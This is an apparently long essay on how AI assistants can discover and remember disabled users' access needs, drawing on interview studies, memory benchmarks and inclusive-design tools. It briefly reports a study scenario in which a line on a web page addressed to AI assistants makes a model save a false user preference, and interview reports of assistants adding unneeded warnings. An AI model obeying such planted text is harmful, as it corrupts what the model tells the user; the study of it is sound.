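Inviting everyone to state their access needs would take more adjustment for an AI assistant. A teacher can ask 30 students at once, but an assistant would need a permanent button for raising needs, or would have to ask each user once and save the reply. Examples of possible requests also matter more than in a classroom, where a hesitant student might hear somebody else ask for a break first.

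Asking about the need rather than the diagnosis is even easier to justify for an assistant than for an employer. Employers may want medical evidence because accommodations can be expensive, but changing the layout of an answer takes almost no effort. An assistant therefore has no reason to ask for proof, and should respond to a minor discomfort as readily as to a disability.

The assistant can confirm a need by restating it in its answer, for instance with "Here are the steps for JAWS on Windows, without a mouse." Someone using an iPhone can then correct the mistake before trying the steps. Asking users to explain an answer back, as in teach-back, would burden anyone who types slowly, and is probably worth it only for something like a medicine dose. An answer can restate a need without meeting it, so the assistant should also check its steps for instructions the user can't follow, like "click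 the green button", before sending them.

Within one conversation, an assistant avoids the handovers that cause so much trouble in the NHS, because the same system asks the question and writes the answer, but the problem returns when the user opens a new chat. The rules for NHS records would work well for an assistant's memory. It should save "needs keyboard commands" instead of "is blind", apply this automatically, and let the user see and correct it. An assistant that notices a change of device could also ask a question like the receptionist's about large print. With a user it has no memory of, an assistant can only check again later in the same conversation, perhaps when the task changes from reading to filling in a form.

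The City of Portland tells staff who don't know how to meet a need to ask the person for more information and to consult coworkers or managers about procedures. An assistant can ask the user and may be able to look things up, but it often can't pass the problem to anyone else. In that case, it should follow Disability Gateway's advice to organisers by saying early that it can't meet the need, explaining why, and suggesting an alternative it can provide. A user who learns in the first minute that the assistant can't produce an accessible PDF still has time to get one elsewhere.

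## What do disabled people tell assistants, and do they want to be asked?

Practitioners learn to ask about a need instead of a diagnosis, and many disabled people already talk to AI assistants about their needs instead of their diagnoses. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Six had a mobility or physical disability, five were blind or had low vision, five had a chronic illness, pain or fatigue, and three were deaf or hard of hearing. Eight had disabilities in more than one category.

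The lead researcher, who uses a wheelchair, did all the interviews and told participants about her disability. This probably made them more candid. She sometimes offered her own experiences as examples, which may have influenced what they said next.

### Needs instead of diagnoses

When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 participants first described an instruction they had given it. A blind participant tells assistants that they use a screen reader and don't want "extraneous punctuation like asterisks". Another participant, who sometimes gets tired, has told an assistant not to give steps that involve switching between windows. A wheelchair user who asks for accessible outings has never named their condition, because the task didn't seem to require it.

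Three participants followed this as a deliberate rule. One, who has multiple sclerosis and a related anxiety disorder, doesn't mention anxiety when asking for help with a bibliography, but when they want feedback on their writing, they tell the assistant about the disorder and ask it to be constructive. Their disabilities are invisible, so they give the diagnosis to explain the request.

Five participants had named a diagnosis or condition, some for medical tasks such as interpreting lab results and others as shorthand for a long list of constraints. A participant with spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles, expected the assistant to infer from the name whether they could stand, but when they asked about a medicine, it warned them not to stand up too quickly.

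Some people had no reason to disclose anything. A hard-of-hearing participant types to assistants and reads the replies, so their hearing makes no difference, but they said they would be more likely to mention it to a voice assistant. A blind participant used to say they were blind when asking which jar held the garlic salt, but finds this less necessary now that assistants have improved.

The blind participant who mentions only a screen reader said that doing so "doesn't really tell the AI much about me personally". That seems optimistic. Most people who use a screen reader are blind or have low vision, so stating a need can also reveal the disability behind it.

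### The assistant and the company behind it

Participants disagreed about whether it is easier to tell an assistant or a person about their disability. Six found the assistant easier, mainly because it needs the information to help and doesn't judge them. Some rideshare drivers had cancelled on one participant after being told that the participant was blind and wouldn't see the car arrive.

Three others told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were thinking about the company that stores the conversation. Taheri and colleagues infer that the two groups had similar standards but pictured different listeners. However, two of the three cautious participants were also among the lightest users, so inexperience may explain some of the difference.

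A much larger survey fits their interpretation. In 2026, the American Foundation for the Blind asked about reading sensitive documents, and 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI tool to a human reader if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI tool if a technology company received the images.

Users may also think about the company behind an assistant after they have disclosed a disability. One participant had written their disability into an assistant's settings to avoid explaining it repeatedly. When the company behind one of their assistants quickly rejected their internship application, they wondered whether it had read their conversations. They had no evidence that it had, but a user can't easily rule it out.

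The participant with multiple sclerosis distrusted the assistant itself. When they asked which jobs would suit their access needs, ChatGPT in effect advised them to get better at taking criticism. They now use it without an account to keep it from building a profile of them, so they have to explain their needs again in every session.

Some people can be this cautious more easily than others. The blind participant who discloses very little has a sighted spouse, a paid visual interpreting service and decades of practice managing without AI. The participant pointed out that other blind people may have to give up more privacy to get the same help.

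### Should an assistant ask about disability?

Taheri and colleagues recommend that assistants not ask about disability, because no participant wanted a profiling question. They add that people tell assistants only what the assistants need to know, as they do with other people. For example, one wheelchair user has never told their employer of five and a half years their diagnosis, and the employer has never asked.

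The interviews give only weak support for this advice. No participant proposed that an assistant should ask, but the interviewer suggested three other designs and never this one. The wheelchair user said they would have answered if ChatGPT had asked which disability they had. The blind participant who discloses very little was uncomfortable with profiling questions. We don't know what the other ten would have thought. The researchers' list of participants' strategies includes telling the assistant to ask questions first, so at least one person wanted questions of some kind.

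The participants were also unusually good at managing without an assistant asking them questions. Several worked in software or assistive technology, and most had used assistants for over a year. The study included few people with cognitive disabilities and few whose disability was recent. Both groups may find it harder to predict what an assistant needs to know.

If an assistant never asks, the user has to predict what it needs to know. A participant with a spinal cord injury said that people learn about the injury by asking, but with an assistant, "You just have to tell it." Someone who wants a day out has to think to mention steps, toilets and how far they can travel from the car before seeing any suggestions. Taheri and colleagues acknowledge this burden and suggest that assistants reduce it by recording access needs once and reusing them.

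People who object to the question "Do you have a disability?" are right. A "yes" wouldn't tell the assistant what to change, and it could prompt the kind of cautious advice that models gave users who said they were autistic. But these reasons not to ask for a diagnosis don't rule out asking what a task requires.

### Asking everyone about the task

Some questions about needs are ordinary parts of a job. A trainer asks every client about injuries, and a waiter may ask every table about allergies. An assistant could do the same in situations like those the participants described:

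| Task | What the participant experienced | A question for anyone with this task |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise plan | Named a spinal cord injury and got exercises that used their wrists | "Which movements should I leave out?" |
| Feedback on writing | Had to mention an anxiety disorder to get constructive comments | "Would you like encouragement, detailed edits or both?" |
| Day out | Had to mention a wheelchair to get accessible suggestions | "Should I avoid steps or long distances?" |

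These questions fit the need-to-know rule, because the task makes clear why the assistant is asking. Like an access check, they don't single anyone out, and they show users what they can request. The participant who disliked profiling questions might well accept them, since they ask only for the kind of instruction this person already gives. But Taheri and colleagues didn't try such questions, so this still needs testing.

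Whether the question is worth everyone's time depends on how many people volunteer the information. Suppose that 10% of people who want an exercise plan need something left out, that an unsuitable plan loses each of them 20 points, and that answering a question takes time worth 0.25 points. If 60% of them mention the need in their request, an assistant that never asks loses an average of 0.8 points per user, because the other 40% get unsuitable plans. Asking everyone who hasn't mentioned a need would take about 0.24 points per user and prevent that loss, as long as people answer fully. Asking would stop being worthwhile only if about 89% of people with a need mentioned it unprompted.

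Asking about the task doesn't settle the worry about what data the company keeps, because a reply like "no steps" goes to the same servers as a diagnosis. An assistant could make the question optional and say whether it will save the reply. The cautious blind participant said they might disclose more if they could see which parts of their data the company would keep.

### Where a need goes after the user states it

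To analyse what happens next, Taheri and colleagues use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting where someone shared it, not that it stays secret.

A flow of information has five elements: the type of information, the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, and the terms on which it is shared, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. For example, a patient tells a physiotherapist about a weak shoulder so that the physiotherapist can plan the treatment. Passing this on to the patient's surgeon is probably still appropriate, but passing the same fact to the patient's employer would violate the patient's privacy.

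A user may mention a need for the sake of one task, but an assistant with memory keeps it for every later task. Seven participants welcomed this because they no longer had to repeat themselves. One blind participant complained that their smart speaker "just cannot remember I'm blind".

But assistants also brought up remembered facts when they weren't relevant. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the cap on the bottle, even if no caregiver is there. The participant has given up correcting it and scrolls past. When another person was planning a trip, the assistant recommended the same wheelchair-taxi company in every answer, even when the question wasn't about transport.

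Assistants sometimes attached a fact to the wrong person. One participant, who does research for clients, found that an assistant had started to treat a client's details as the participant's own, and listed the participant as working for organisations they had never worked for.

Assistants also carried facts across boundaries that users had set up on purpose. The participant with the caregivers keeps separate personas for nutrition and mental health in the same assistant. When they asked it where to have dinner with a friend, without using either persona, it objected that a restaurant didn't fit their diet. Their reaction was "I'm not asking the diet one!"

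The opposite failure was at least as common. Five participants had an assistant ignore a physical constraint they had told it about. One had discussed their muscular dystrophy in detail while planning a diet. When they then mentioned feeling unwell, the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk. Contextual integrity is less useful here because the assistant failed to use relevant information, rather than using it in the wrong context. Making the assistant remember less to fix the privacy problems would make this failure more common.

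### How often assistants misuse what they remember

The interviews can't show how common these failures are, because they include only what people noticed and remembered. Some recent tests measure the failures directly. In *RealCompanion* (2026), models received parts of a person's real conversation history along with questions that didn't call for it. The models used the history anyway for about 51–61% of those questions, depending on how the researchers selected and presented it.

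How the researchers presented the passages mattered more than how they selected them. Under the original labels, models misused passages selected by search 60.8% of the time and the most recent passages 54.2% of the time. When both sets had the same label and order, the result reversed, with rates of 50.8% for the search results and 59.2% for the recent passages. The margins of error overlap, but developers may be able to reduce misuse just by changing how they introduce memories to the model.

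Saved preferences can also make an assistant leave out facts that a user needs for a decision, which is much harder for the user to notice than an irrelevant remark. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines this problem using 100 scenarios in 25 fields, with preferences that come from the user, the model or elsewhere. In one scenario, the model notes after an unrelated chat that the user is "not good with numbers". In another, the user asks for a summary of a web page, and a line on the page addressed to AI assistants causes the model to save a false preference. One AI model wrote the scenarios, another checked them, and a single person reviewed them, so they may not reflect how often such omissions affect real users.

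For atypical users, these omissions could be serious. Someone who asks for short answers because listening to a screen reader is tiring still needs to hear warnings. An assistant that saves only "prefers brief answers" loses the reason for the request, which is the best guide to what it can leave out.

### Relevance and provenance

Two participants found it acceptable for an assistant to bring up a remembered fact if it was relevant to the current request. The wheelchair user added that the assistant should say where the fact came from and why it is using it. It might write, "You said last month that you use a wheelchair, so I've left out two cafés with steps." A user booking a table for someone else could then correct the mistake.

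Checking for relevance would prevent most of the reminders about bottle caps and taxis. The argument about dinner is harder to prevent, because a diet is related to restaurants. *PairPref* (2026) makes the same point about memory in general: "Appropriate memory use depends on more than topical relevance." Its tests change only the situation, keeping the user's preference and request the same. A person's diet could matter for dinner at home but not for a friend's birthday.

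Explaining the basis for a suggestion would help more with mistaken identity. If an assistant says it is suggesting something because the user works for a certain organisation, someone who doesn't work there will notice. But only one participant asked for this, and explanations make answers longer. An assistant could explain itself only when a fact about the user changes what it recommends, and not when it is just using a familiar layout.

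Neither test would have prevented the advice to take a walk. To catch such advice, Taheri and colleagues suggest that an assistant check each recommendation against the user's stated constraints before giving it. They also suggest that it cite a source for claims about accessibility or mark them as unverified. Five participants already checked such claims or the formatting of documents, often with a sighted friend or relative.

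Developers could record where each fact applies. *HabitusMem* (2026) suggests that this helps but isn't enough. Its structured records preserved distinctions that ordinary notes lost, such as whether the user wanted something for themselves or as a gift. But the model that read the records didn't always act on them.

### What participants wanted to control

The interviewer asked about a control on each message that would let users choose whether the assistant remembers it. Four of the eight participants who discussed this control declined it. One said they couldn't tell in advance when a fact would matter. Another said they don't notice when the assistant saves something, so they wouldn't notice if it didn't.

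Control over what the assistant has stored was more popular. All five participants who discussed a visible record of stored facts, or of where the facts in an answer came from, liked the idea. One wanted a single button for managing memory in each conversation, because the existing settings are several clicks deep. Others wanted time limits, such as forgetting a project once it is finished. A blind participant was happy for the assistant to remember everything as long as nobody else could open the account.

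One participant also wanted to switch off warnings they didn't need. They receive disability benefits, and the assistant kept reminding them not to do anything that might affect their payments. Taheri and colleagues say such a switch should apply only to a named condition and be easy to reverse, since turning off all warnings could hide one the user needs.

Without good controls, some participants find their own ways to manage the information assistants have about them. One uses different assistants for business and personal life, because untangling mixed-up facts is harder than explaining something again. Another regularly asks each assistant what information it has about them, finds the answer "90% right" and corrects the rest. These methods suit people who are comfortable with technology and have time to spare.

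The participants' reactions suggest that how widely an assistant uses a fact should depend partly on the kind of fact. A request for keyboard commands is useful in almost any computing task. A detail about morning caregivers or a symptom is useful in far fewer, so the assistant should use it only in the task where the user mentioned it. Taheri and colleagues similarly recommend storing each memory with its original context and a default limit on where it applies, which the user can widen.

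### What ChatGPT saved

Users can control an assistant's memories of them only if they know what it has saved. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* analysed data from 80 ChatGPT users, 65 of whom had at least one memory entry, for a total of 2,050 entries. The users had used their right under European data protection law to obtain their data, then donated it.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that", in the preceding message. A search for particular words can miss indirect requests, but it is unlikely to miss enough to change the overall result.

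Health information appeared in the saved memories of 35% of participants. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asked. GPT-4o labelled the entries, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average, so the exact 35% figure is uncertain.

Most of the entries were faithful to what people had written. GPT-4o rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as reasonable inferences, and about 9% as having weak or no support. In one of the weaker cases, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

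But accurate entries don't prevent the failures that disabled participants described. The caregivers do loosen bottle caps in the morning, but the assistant had no record of when this matters. A test that compares entries with conversations won't reveal that gap.

The same researchers built a tool that rewrites messages to remove personal information before an assistant can save it. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. Participants who state only their needs do something similar themselves. Asking "Give me a step-free route" gets the same route as also explaining why they need it, and gives the assistant less to store.

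### When the user's life changes

A saved need can also go out of date without the user saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer a new preference from a life event. In its example, a user who enjoys philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks, but mentions only the new job.

The researchers generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Models then read a user's whole history and chose which of five replies would suit that user now. When a user's preference had changed, one of the wrong replies suited the old preference.

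The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history. Outdated replies made up 29.2% of the errors on average, compared with 25% if the errors had been evenly spread, and models were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. These differences are consistent but small, so reliance on outdated preferences explains only part of the poor performance.

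A follow-up test with two newer models gives clearer evidence. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues removed everything from the history except the relevant conversations:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Notes the model had made from them | 21.5% | 42.0% |

When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, so finding the right conversations evidently wasn't the main difficulty. People could usually infer the change without that sentence. In a separate check of 60 questions, at least two of the three annotators picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of them after reading about the old preference and the event.

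Searching the history for relevant passages didn't help either. With a keyword search, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. A message about a new job or a diagnosis may not mention the preference it affects, so a search for that preference can miss the message.

The users were simulated, and the conversations were mostly things like emotional support and storytelling. Access needs may be easier to infer, since a broken wrist obviously affects typing. Even so, the benefit of one explicit sentence is a good reason to ask. If a user mentions a shoulder operation, the assistant could ask whether it changes which exercises they can do.

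An assistant shouldn't ask about every saved preference after every event. Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about new experiences they had planned. Of the experiences that went ahead, 17.5% were followed by large changes in several of the preferences people had thought might be affected. By that measure, asking after each event would be unnecessary about five times in six. The assistant could wait until a saved preference is relevant, then check it in its answer: "I've kept to one-handed steps. Is that still right after your operation?"

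How often someone wants an assistant to check with them may also change. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) notes that people's preferences about how an assistant interacts with them vary with the situation and over time. It provides a simulated environment for testing whether an assistant can learn these preferences from a user's reactions. Someone who welcomes a question while planning a holiday may not want one when they need an answer on a train platform.

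### Profiles that users write

Users can write their needs into the custom instructions on an assistant's settings page instead of relying on memory. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in September 2026 ChatGPT allowed 1,500 characters of instructions on its free plan and 5,000 on its paid plans. The free limit is around 250 words, which is enough for several needs but not for many exceptions.

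A written profile solves some of the problems with automatic memory. Users know what it contains because they wrote it, and they can state a need without naming a diagnosis. They can also say when the need applies, for example "When you plan a journey, avoid steps". But they have to foresee which needs will matter, find the setting, and remember to update the profile. Automatic memory takes less effort, which matters most to people who find typing difficult.

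An assistant may not follow a user's written profile. One participant in the interviews had described a wheelchair and an eye tracker in an assistant's instructions, but the assistant still suggested unworkable things.

People who use several assistants may have to write the same profile several times. Accessibility specialists worked on this problem long before chatbots. AccessForAll, which became the international standard ISO/IEC 24751 in 2008, lets learners record functional needs, such as captions or larger text, without naming a disability. Software can then match the record to suitable learning materials. The Global Public Inclusive Infrastructure (GPII), a later project, aimed to let people carry their settings from one device to another, so that a library computer, for example, could enlarge its text as soon as someone who needed it signed in.

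These profiles use a fixed list of terms, which software can check easily. If a profile requires captions, a program can reject a video without them. But the list leaves out the rarest needs, so a portable profile for assistants could combine standard entries with free text.

AI companies have begun to make memories portable as well. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for copying memories from other assistants into Gemini. In Google's demonstration, the user pastes in a summary that another assistant wrote from months of chats. Gaertner objects that such a log records a system's interpretation of what someone meant, and that a friend, unlike a log, forgets things and checks in. The tool could save a disabled user a lot of repetition, but it could also carry over an old mistake, such as a client's job recorded as the user's own.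 Users should be able to review each entry before importing it.

Any portable profile also raises the problem of contextual integrity. A complete list of someone's needs reveals a lot about them, and the fact that a user can't climb stairs is irrelevant to a recipe website. The profile should release only the entries that a task requires. The participant who keeps business and personal life in separate assistants would probably refuse to share more than that.

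A profile can also help an assistant decide when to ask. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the user's profile for preferences relevant to the request and asks a question only if it finds none. In conversations where the profile didn't contain enough information, the system scored 68.4%, compared with 54.2% for the best alternative built on the same small model. GPT-4.1 judged the results, and the test covered preferences in general, not access needs.

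This approach would suit many of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed, because it follows instructions they have already given and asks only about what is missing. It depends on treating a blank in the user's profile as unknown. If the profile doesn't mention stairs, the user may be able to climb them, or may never have needed to say that they can't. The assistant should ask before it plans a steep walk and save the answer, even if stairs are fine, so that it doesn't have to ask again.

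## How can needs be found when the user cannot name them?

A written profile, a clarifying question and an open invitation all rely on users to say what they need. Some users can't, and the remedy depends on why:

| Why the user can't name the need | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| They don't know what is available | Someone struggles with mouse instructions, unaware that the assistant can give keyboard ones | Saying what else the assistant can do |
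| They have never tried anything that fits better | Someone has heard of high-contrast text but never used it | Trying it |
| They have got used to doing without | Someone gave up on videos years ago because so few had captions | An offer, with no argument about whether they need it |
| They can't easily put it into words | Someone finds answers hard to follow but can't tell why | Versions to choose from or correct |

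The Inclusive Design Guide's *Personal Discovery* explains why asking "what works for you?" isn't enough when someone has never tried the alternative. It gives the example of a traveller who sleeps in an unfamiliar bed and discovers that a different kind of pillow helps with neck pain, which no question about pillows would have revealed before the trip.

### Preferences that people form while answering

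Even people who answer readily may be forming their preference as they speak. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which two equivalent ways of asking produced opposite answers. In one of them, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
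| Riskier bet | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. They then named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

An earlier experiment suggests that this isn't just indifference. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave similar bets to 173 students. Of these, 127 later put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. They rated their preferences as just as strong when their answers conflicted as when they were consistent.

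Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so the odds count for more. A question draws attention to information that resembles the answer it asks for. In line with this, Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money. Similarly, an assistant that asks "How long should my answers be?" may lead the user to think about length when the trouble is vocabulary.

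The effect is robust, and Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues found it again more than 40 years later in *Preference Reversals* (2015). But asking people whether they can climb stairs doesn't change whether they can. They are more likely to form an opinion on the spot about an unfamiliar remedy, such as whether a shorter answer would suit them better than a simpler one.

### Getting used to doing without

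Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to the options open to them. Suppose a woman who is slowly losing her hearing stops going to dinners with friends and says she prefers quiet evenings. She may have come to like quiet evenings, or she may have given up on following the conversation at dinner and would go back if she had live captions.

But this idea gives other people a reason to disbelieve her. Begon (2018), in *Disability, rationality, and justice*, notes that many disabled people reject the common assumption that disability is a disadvantage, and asks whom we should trust. Begon describes pervasive mistrust of such groups as a serious "epistemic injustice", meaning a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge. Reynolds and Timpe, in *Disability and Social Epistemology*, also discuss how regularly other people do not accept what disabled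 people say about their own well-being. Everyone adjusts their wants to their circumstances, so it would be unfair to treat only disabled people's contentment as suspect.

Taking every contented answer at face value also has a drawback if the person has never had the alternative. An assistant can tell the woman that live captions exist and offer to explain how to try them at a table of six, without having to decide whether her preference is adaptive. If she isn't interested, or tries them and still prefers quiet evenings, it should believe her and stop offering. It should also make the offer to anyone who mentions trouble following conversations, not just to people whose contentment it doubts.

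### Two drafts instead of a question

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay and feels that the tone of the draft is wrong. The assistant asks what tone they want, but they don't know. A highly emotional version is too much, and a toned-down one is too distant. The user realises only after several more attempts that they want to reveal something personal in a restrained way.

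When users cannot name what they need, an assistant can find out faster by writing two brief drafts that differ clearly in one respect, asking which is closer, and building on the answer. Neither draft has to be right, because comparing two wrong ones can still help the user work out what the right one would be like.

Kim and colleagues trained models to do this with simulated users whose wishes run from vague to specific. A user who wants an animal in a poem may come to realise that it should be a pet, and then that it should be a cat, but can't ask for a cat at the start. If $I_t$ is the set of wishes the user has discovered by turn *t*, the reward for a reply of length *L* is

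$$R = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\big(\lambda \max(0, L - \tau),\, 1\big).$$

The model earns a point for each newly discovered wish and loses up to a point for exceeding the length τ, with λ setting how fast the penalty grows. Because the penalty stops at one point, a reply that uncovers two wishes always earns a positive score, even if it is so long that it might burden someone using a screen reader.

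The researchers first instructed two small models to help users discover what they wanted. Qwen3 offered concrete options, and its discovery score in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0 out of 100. Llama 3.1 mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its score in drawing tasks fell from 45.6 to 40.0. After training, the best version of Qwen3 scored 45.2 in creative writing.

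The researchers partly built the conclusion into the simulation by programming the users to be unable to answer open questions about wishes they hadn't yet formed. They also counted a question that names the wish, such as "Should it be a cat?", as a success. So the results support using concrete suggestions rather than vague questions, but not necessarily drafts rather than questions.

Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen3. Among users of the trained version, 84% rated their satisfaction with the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Users of the trained version tended to finish sooner, but some found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised".

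Offering options at every turn doesn't work well either. One version of Qwen3 often did this and discovered slightly less in creative writing than the untrained model. The most successful version alternated between offering options and developing the one the user picked.

### A draft to correct

Another method is critiquing, in which a recommender system (a program that suggests things such as films or products) shows the user an item, the user objects to something about it, and the system looks for an item that meets the objection. The survey *Critiquing-based recommenders* distinguishes systems that accept objections in ordinary language, systems that suggest objections to pick from, and systems that let users build their own.

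In *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*, Chen and Pu found that people made more accurate decisions, with less mental effort, when they made their own critiques than when the system proposed them. *Experiments on the Preference-Based* (2010) reports that critiquing examples also makes users more certain of their preferences than a ranked list does. Its explanation is that people build their preferences step by step, which fits Slovic's account.

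An assistant can similarly give a short first answer and ask what is wrong with it. Pointing out a flaw can be easier than describing a good answer, as the email task in the GATE experiments suggested. But users still have to put the objection into words, and "not quite right" doesn't tell the assistant what to change. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the untrained model responded to vague feedback by revising small details of the same story. The trained model offered three different directions, and the user recognised the one they wanted. An assistant could ask for a correction first, then offer contrasting drafts if the reply is vague.

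### Trying settings and keeping what works

Some needs become clear only in use. *Personalizing Interfaces Using an Inclusive Design Approach* (Ayotte, Vass and colleagues, 2014) points out that people can't state a preference about settings if they don't know that settings can be changed. The Inclusive Design Research Centre has designed tools that let people try out computer settings, and these tools could also supply the first entries for a portable profile.

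The team's "explore tool" lets users try a setting, undo it if they dislike it, and save it if it helps. Being able to undo matters because someone who can barely use a computer may be afraid of losing the access they have. The team also designed "starter combos", which switch on several related settings at once. One labelled "No mouse" might turn on a group of keyboard settings. The aim is to reach a "good enough" state from which the user can carry on or refine the settings.

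Preferences for Global Access' *First Discovery Tool Architecture* describes a simpler tool for people who have no saved settings. The tool presents one setting at a time and reads its own text aloud, so people don't need to know how to use a screen reader first. Changes to settings such as text size appear on the screen immediately. Its question about captions is "Do you want to see text for speech (captions) when playing videos?", which a person can answer without already knowing the word "captions".

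Fluid Project's *Sketch*, an early design, goes further and starts with several kinds of help turned on. The screen shows large, high-contrast text, a voice reads it out, and the tool moves through the choices automatically so that the user can select one with a single switch. Users then turn off what they don't need. This avoids the common problem of needing a mouse to find the setting that would let them work without one.

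Ayotte, Brennan and colleagues (2016), in *A Tool for Capturing Essential Preferences*, report that people who tested a version of the tool without previews couldn't tell how the settings would affect what they wanted to read. The team added a panel that showed the effect live. In tests in educational and senior settings, most participants understood the choices, and some found helpful options they hadn't known about. This is good evidence that not knowing which options exist is an obstacle, though understanding a setting during a test doesn't guarantee benefiting from it a month later.

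An assistant can offer a trial during a real task. After a long set of instructions, it might write, "Here is the next part as a checklist. Shall I keep doing this?" Anyone who dislikes checklists can decline after seeing a few lines, without having to answer an abstract question about layout.

### Sorting pictures

People with dementia, a learning disability or another condition that affects communication may struggle to describe a need even when they know what it is. Talking Mats, a method from the University of Stirling in Scotland, lets them answer by placing pictures. *TalkingMats as a decision aid to promote involvement in choice and decision-making* describes three sets of symbols, for the topic, the options within it and a scale. If the topic is housework, a helper might hand over pictures of cooking and shopping one at a time, and the person places each under the point on the scale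 that matches how they feel about it. *Creativity in public involvement* describes a group that used a three-point scale of positive, neutral and negative.

Breaking a subject into small pieces can help people work out what they think as well as express it. *Alternative and Augmentative Communication Technologies for Supporting Adults With Mild Intellectual Disabilities* cites clinicians who thought the method could help a patient make sense of aspects of their mental health, something that had been difficult in ordinary consultations.

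Early evidence for Talking Mats was promising, but the studies were small. *Methods and approaches to facilitate inclusion of the views, perspectives and preferences*, a review of research with people who have moderate to severe dementia, reports that Talking Mats made communication more effective than the alternatives did. *Shared decision-making for people living with dementia in extended care settings* describes a study of 18 people with dementia and their carers. Satisfaction with the discussions improved, but the carers felt significantly more involved than the people with dementia did.

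The first randomised trial found no benefit. Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson (2026), in *Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia*, assigned 101 people who received home care in Sweden to discuss their needs with a care manager, either with or without the mats. Those who used the mats rated their involvement at 3.82 out of 4 on average, and those who didn't rated it at 3.62, which wasn't a significant difference. Satisfaction was 5.07 out of 7 with the mats and 5.18 without.

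Scores were high in both groups, which left little room for the mats to improve them. The same staff ran both kinds of conversation, so their training may have improved the ordinary ones too. About a quarter of participants gave no answers after the first conversation, and 35% gave none after the second, which was with a nursing assistant. Most importantly, the trial measured how involved people felt, not whether staff learned about needs they would otherwise have missed.

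Staff who had used the method also rated its suitability lower than those who had just finished training (3.37 versus 4.13 out of 5), although the two groups weren't entirely the same people. In interviews, staff said conversations took longer with the mats.

An assistant could borrow the format for users who want it, with cards to sort into "helps", "not sure" and "gets in the way". The "not sure" pile would be a useful list of things to try. The trial excluded people with severe sight loss, and pictures alone would shut out blind users, so each card would need a text description.

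### When a user keeps asking for shorter answers

Suppose a user asks how to connect a laptop to a new router and replies to each answer with "shorter, please". They may want less text, but they may also be struggling with technical words or losing their place between reading a step and carrying it out. A short answer is easier than a long one in all three cases, so "shorter" is a reasonable request. If the assistant asks "How would you like it?", they will probably say "shorter" again.

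Cutting the text helps only the person who wants less of it. For someone who struggles with the vocabulary, it may remove the explanations and leave the jargon. The assistant could instead show three samples of the answer:

| | Sample | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Join the SSID on the router's label using the WPA2 key. Then change the admin password." | Less text |
| 2 | "Find the sticker on the router. It gives the name of your Wi-Fi and the password. On your laptop, click the Wi-Fi symbol, choose that name and type the password. Then change the password that protects the router's settings." | Plainer words |
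| 3 | "Locate the SSID and WPA2 key on the router's label. Say 'next' when you have them." | One step at a time |

Samples 1 and 3 have 16 words each and use the same technical terms, so a choice between them is about pace. Sample 2 uses plainer words and is longer, at 39 words. If a user who has been asking for shorter answers picks sample 2, they almost certainly need plainer words. If sample 3 had also used plainer words, a user's choice of sample 3 would have been harder to interpret.

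Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of the people who keep asking for shorter answers want less text, 30% need plainer words and 20% need one step at a time. An assistant that just cuts the text is right for 50% of them. If people shown a sample of each kind of answer pick the one that fits them 80% of the time, an assistant that follows their choice is right for 80%.

It will still make mistakes, especially about the rarest need. When someone picks sample 3, the probability that they need one step at a time is

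$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.67.$$

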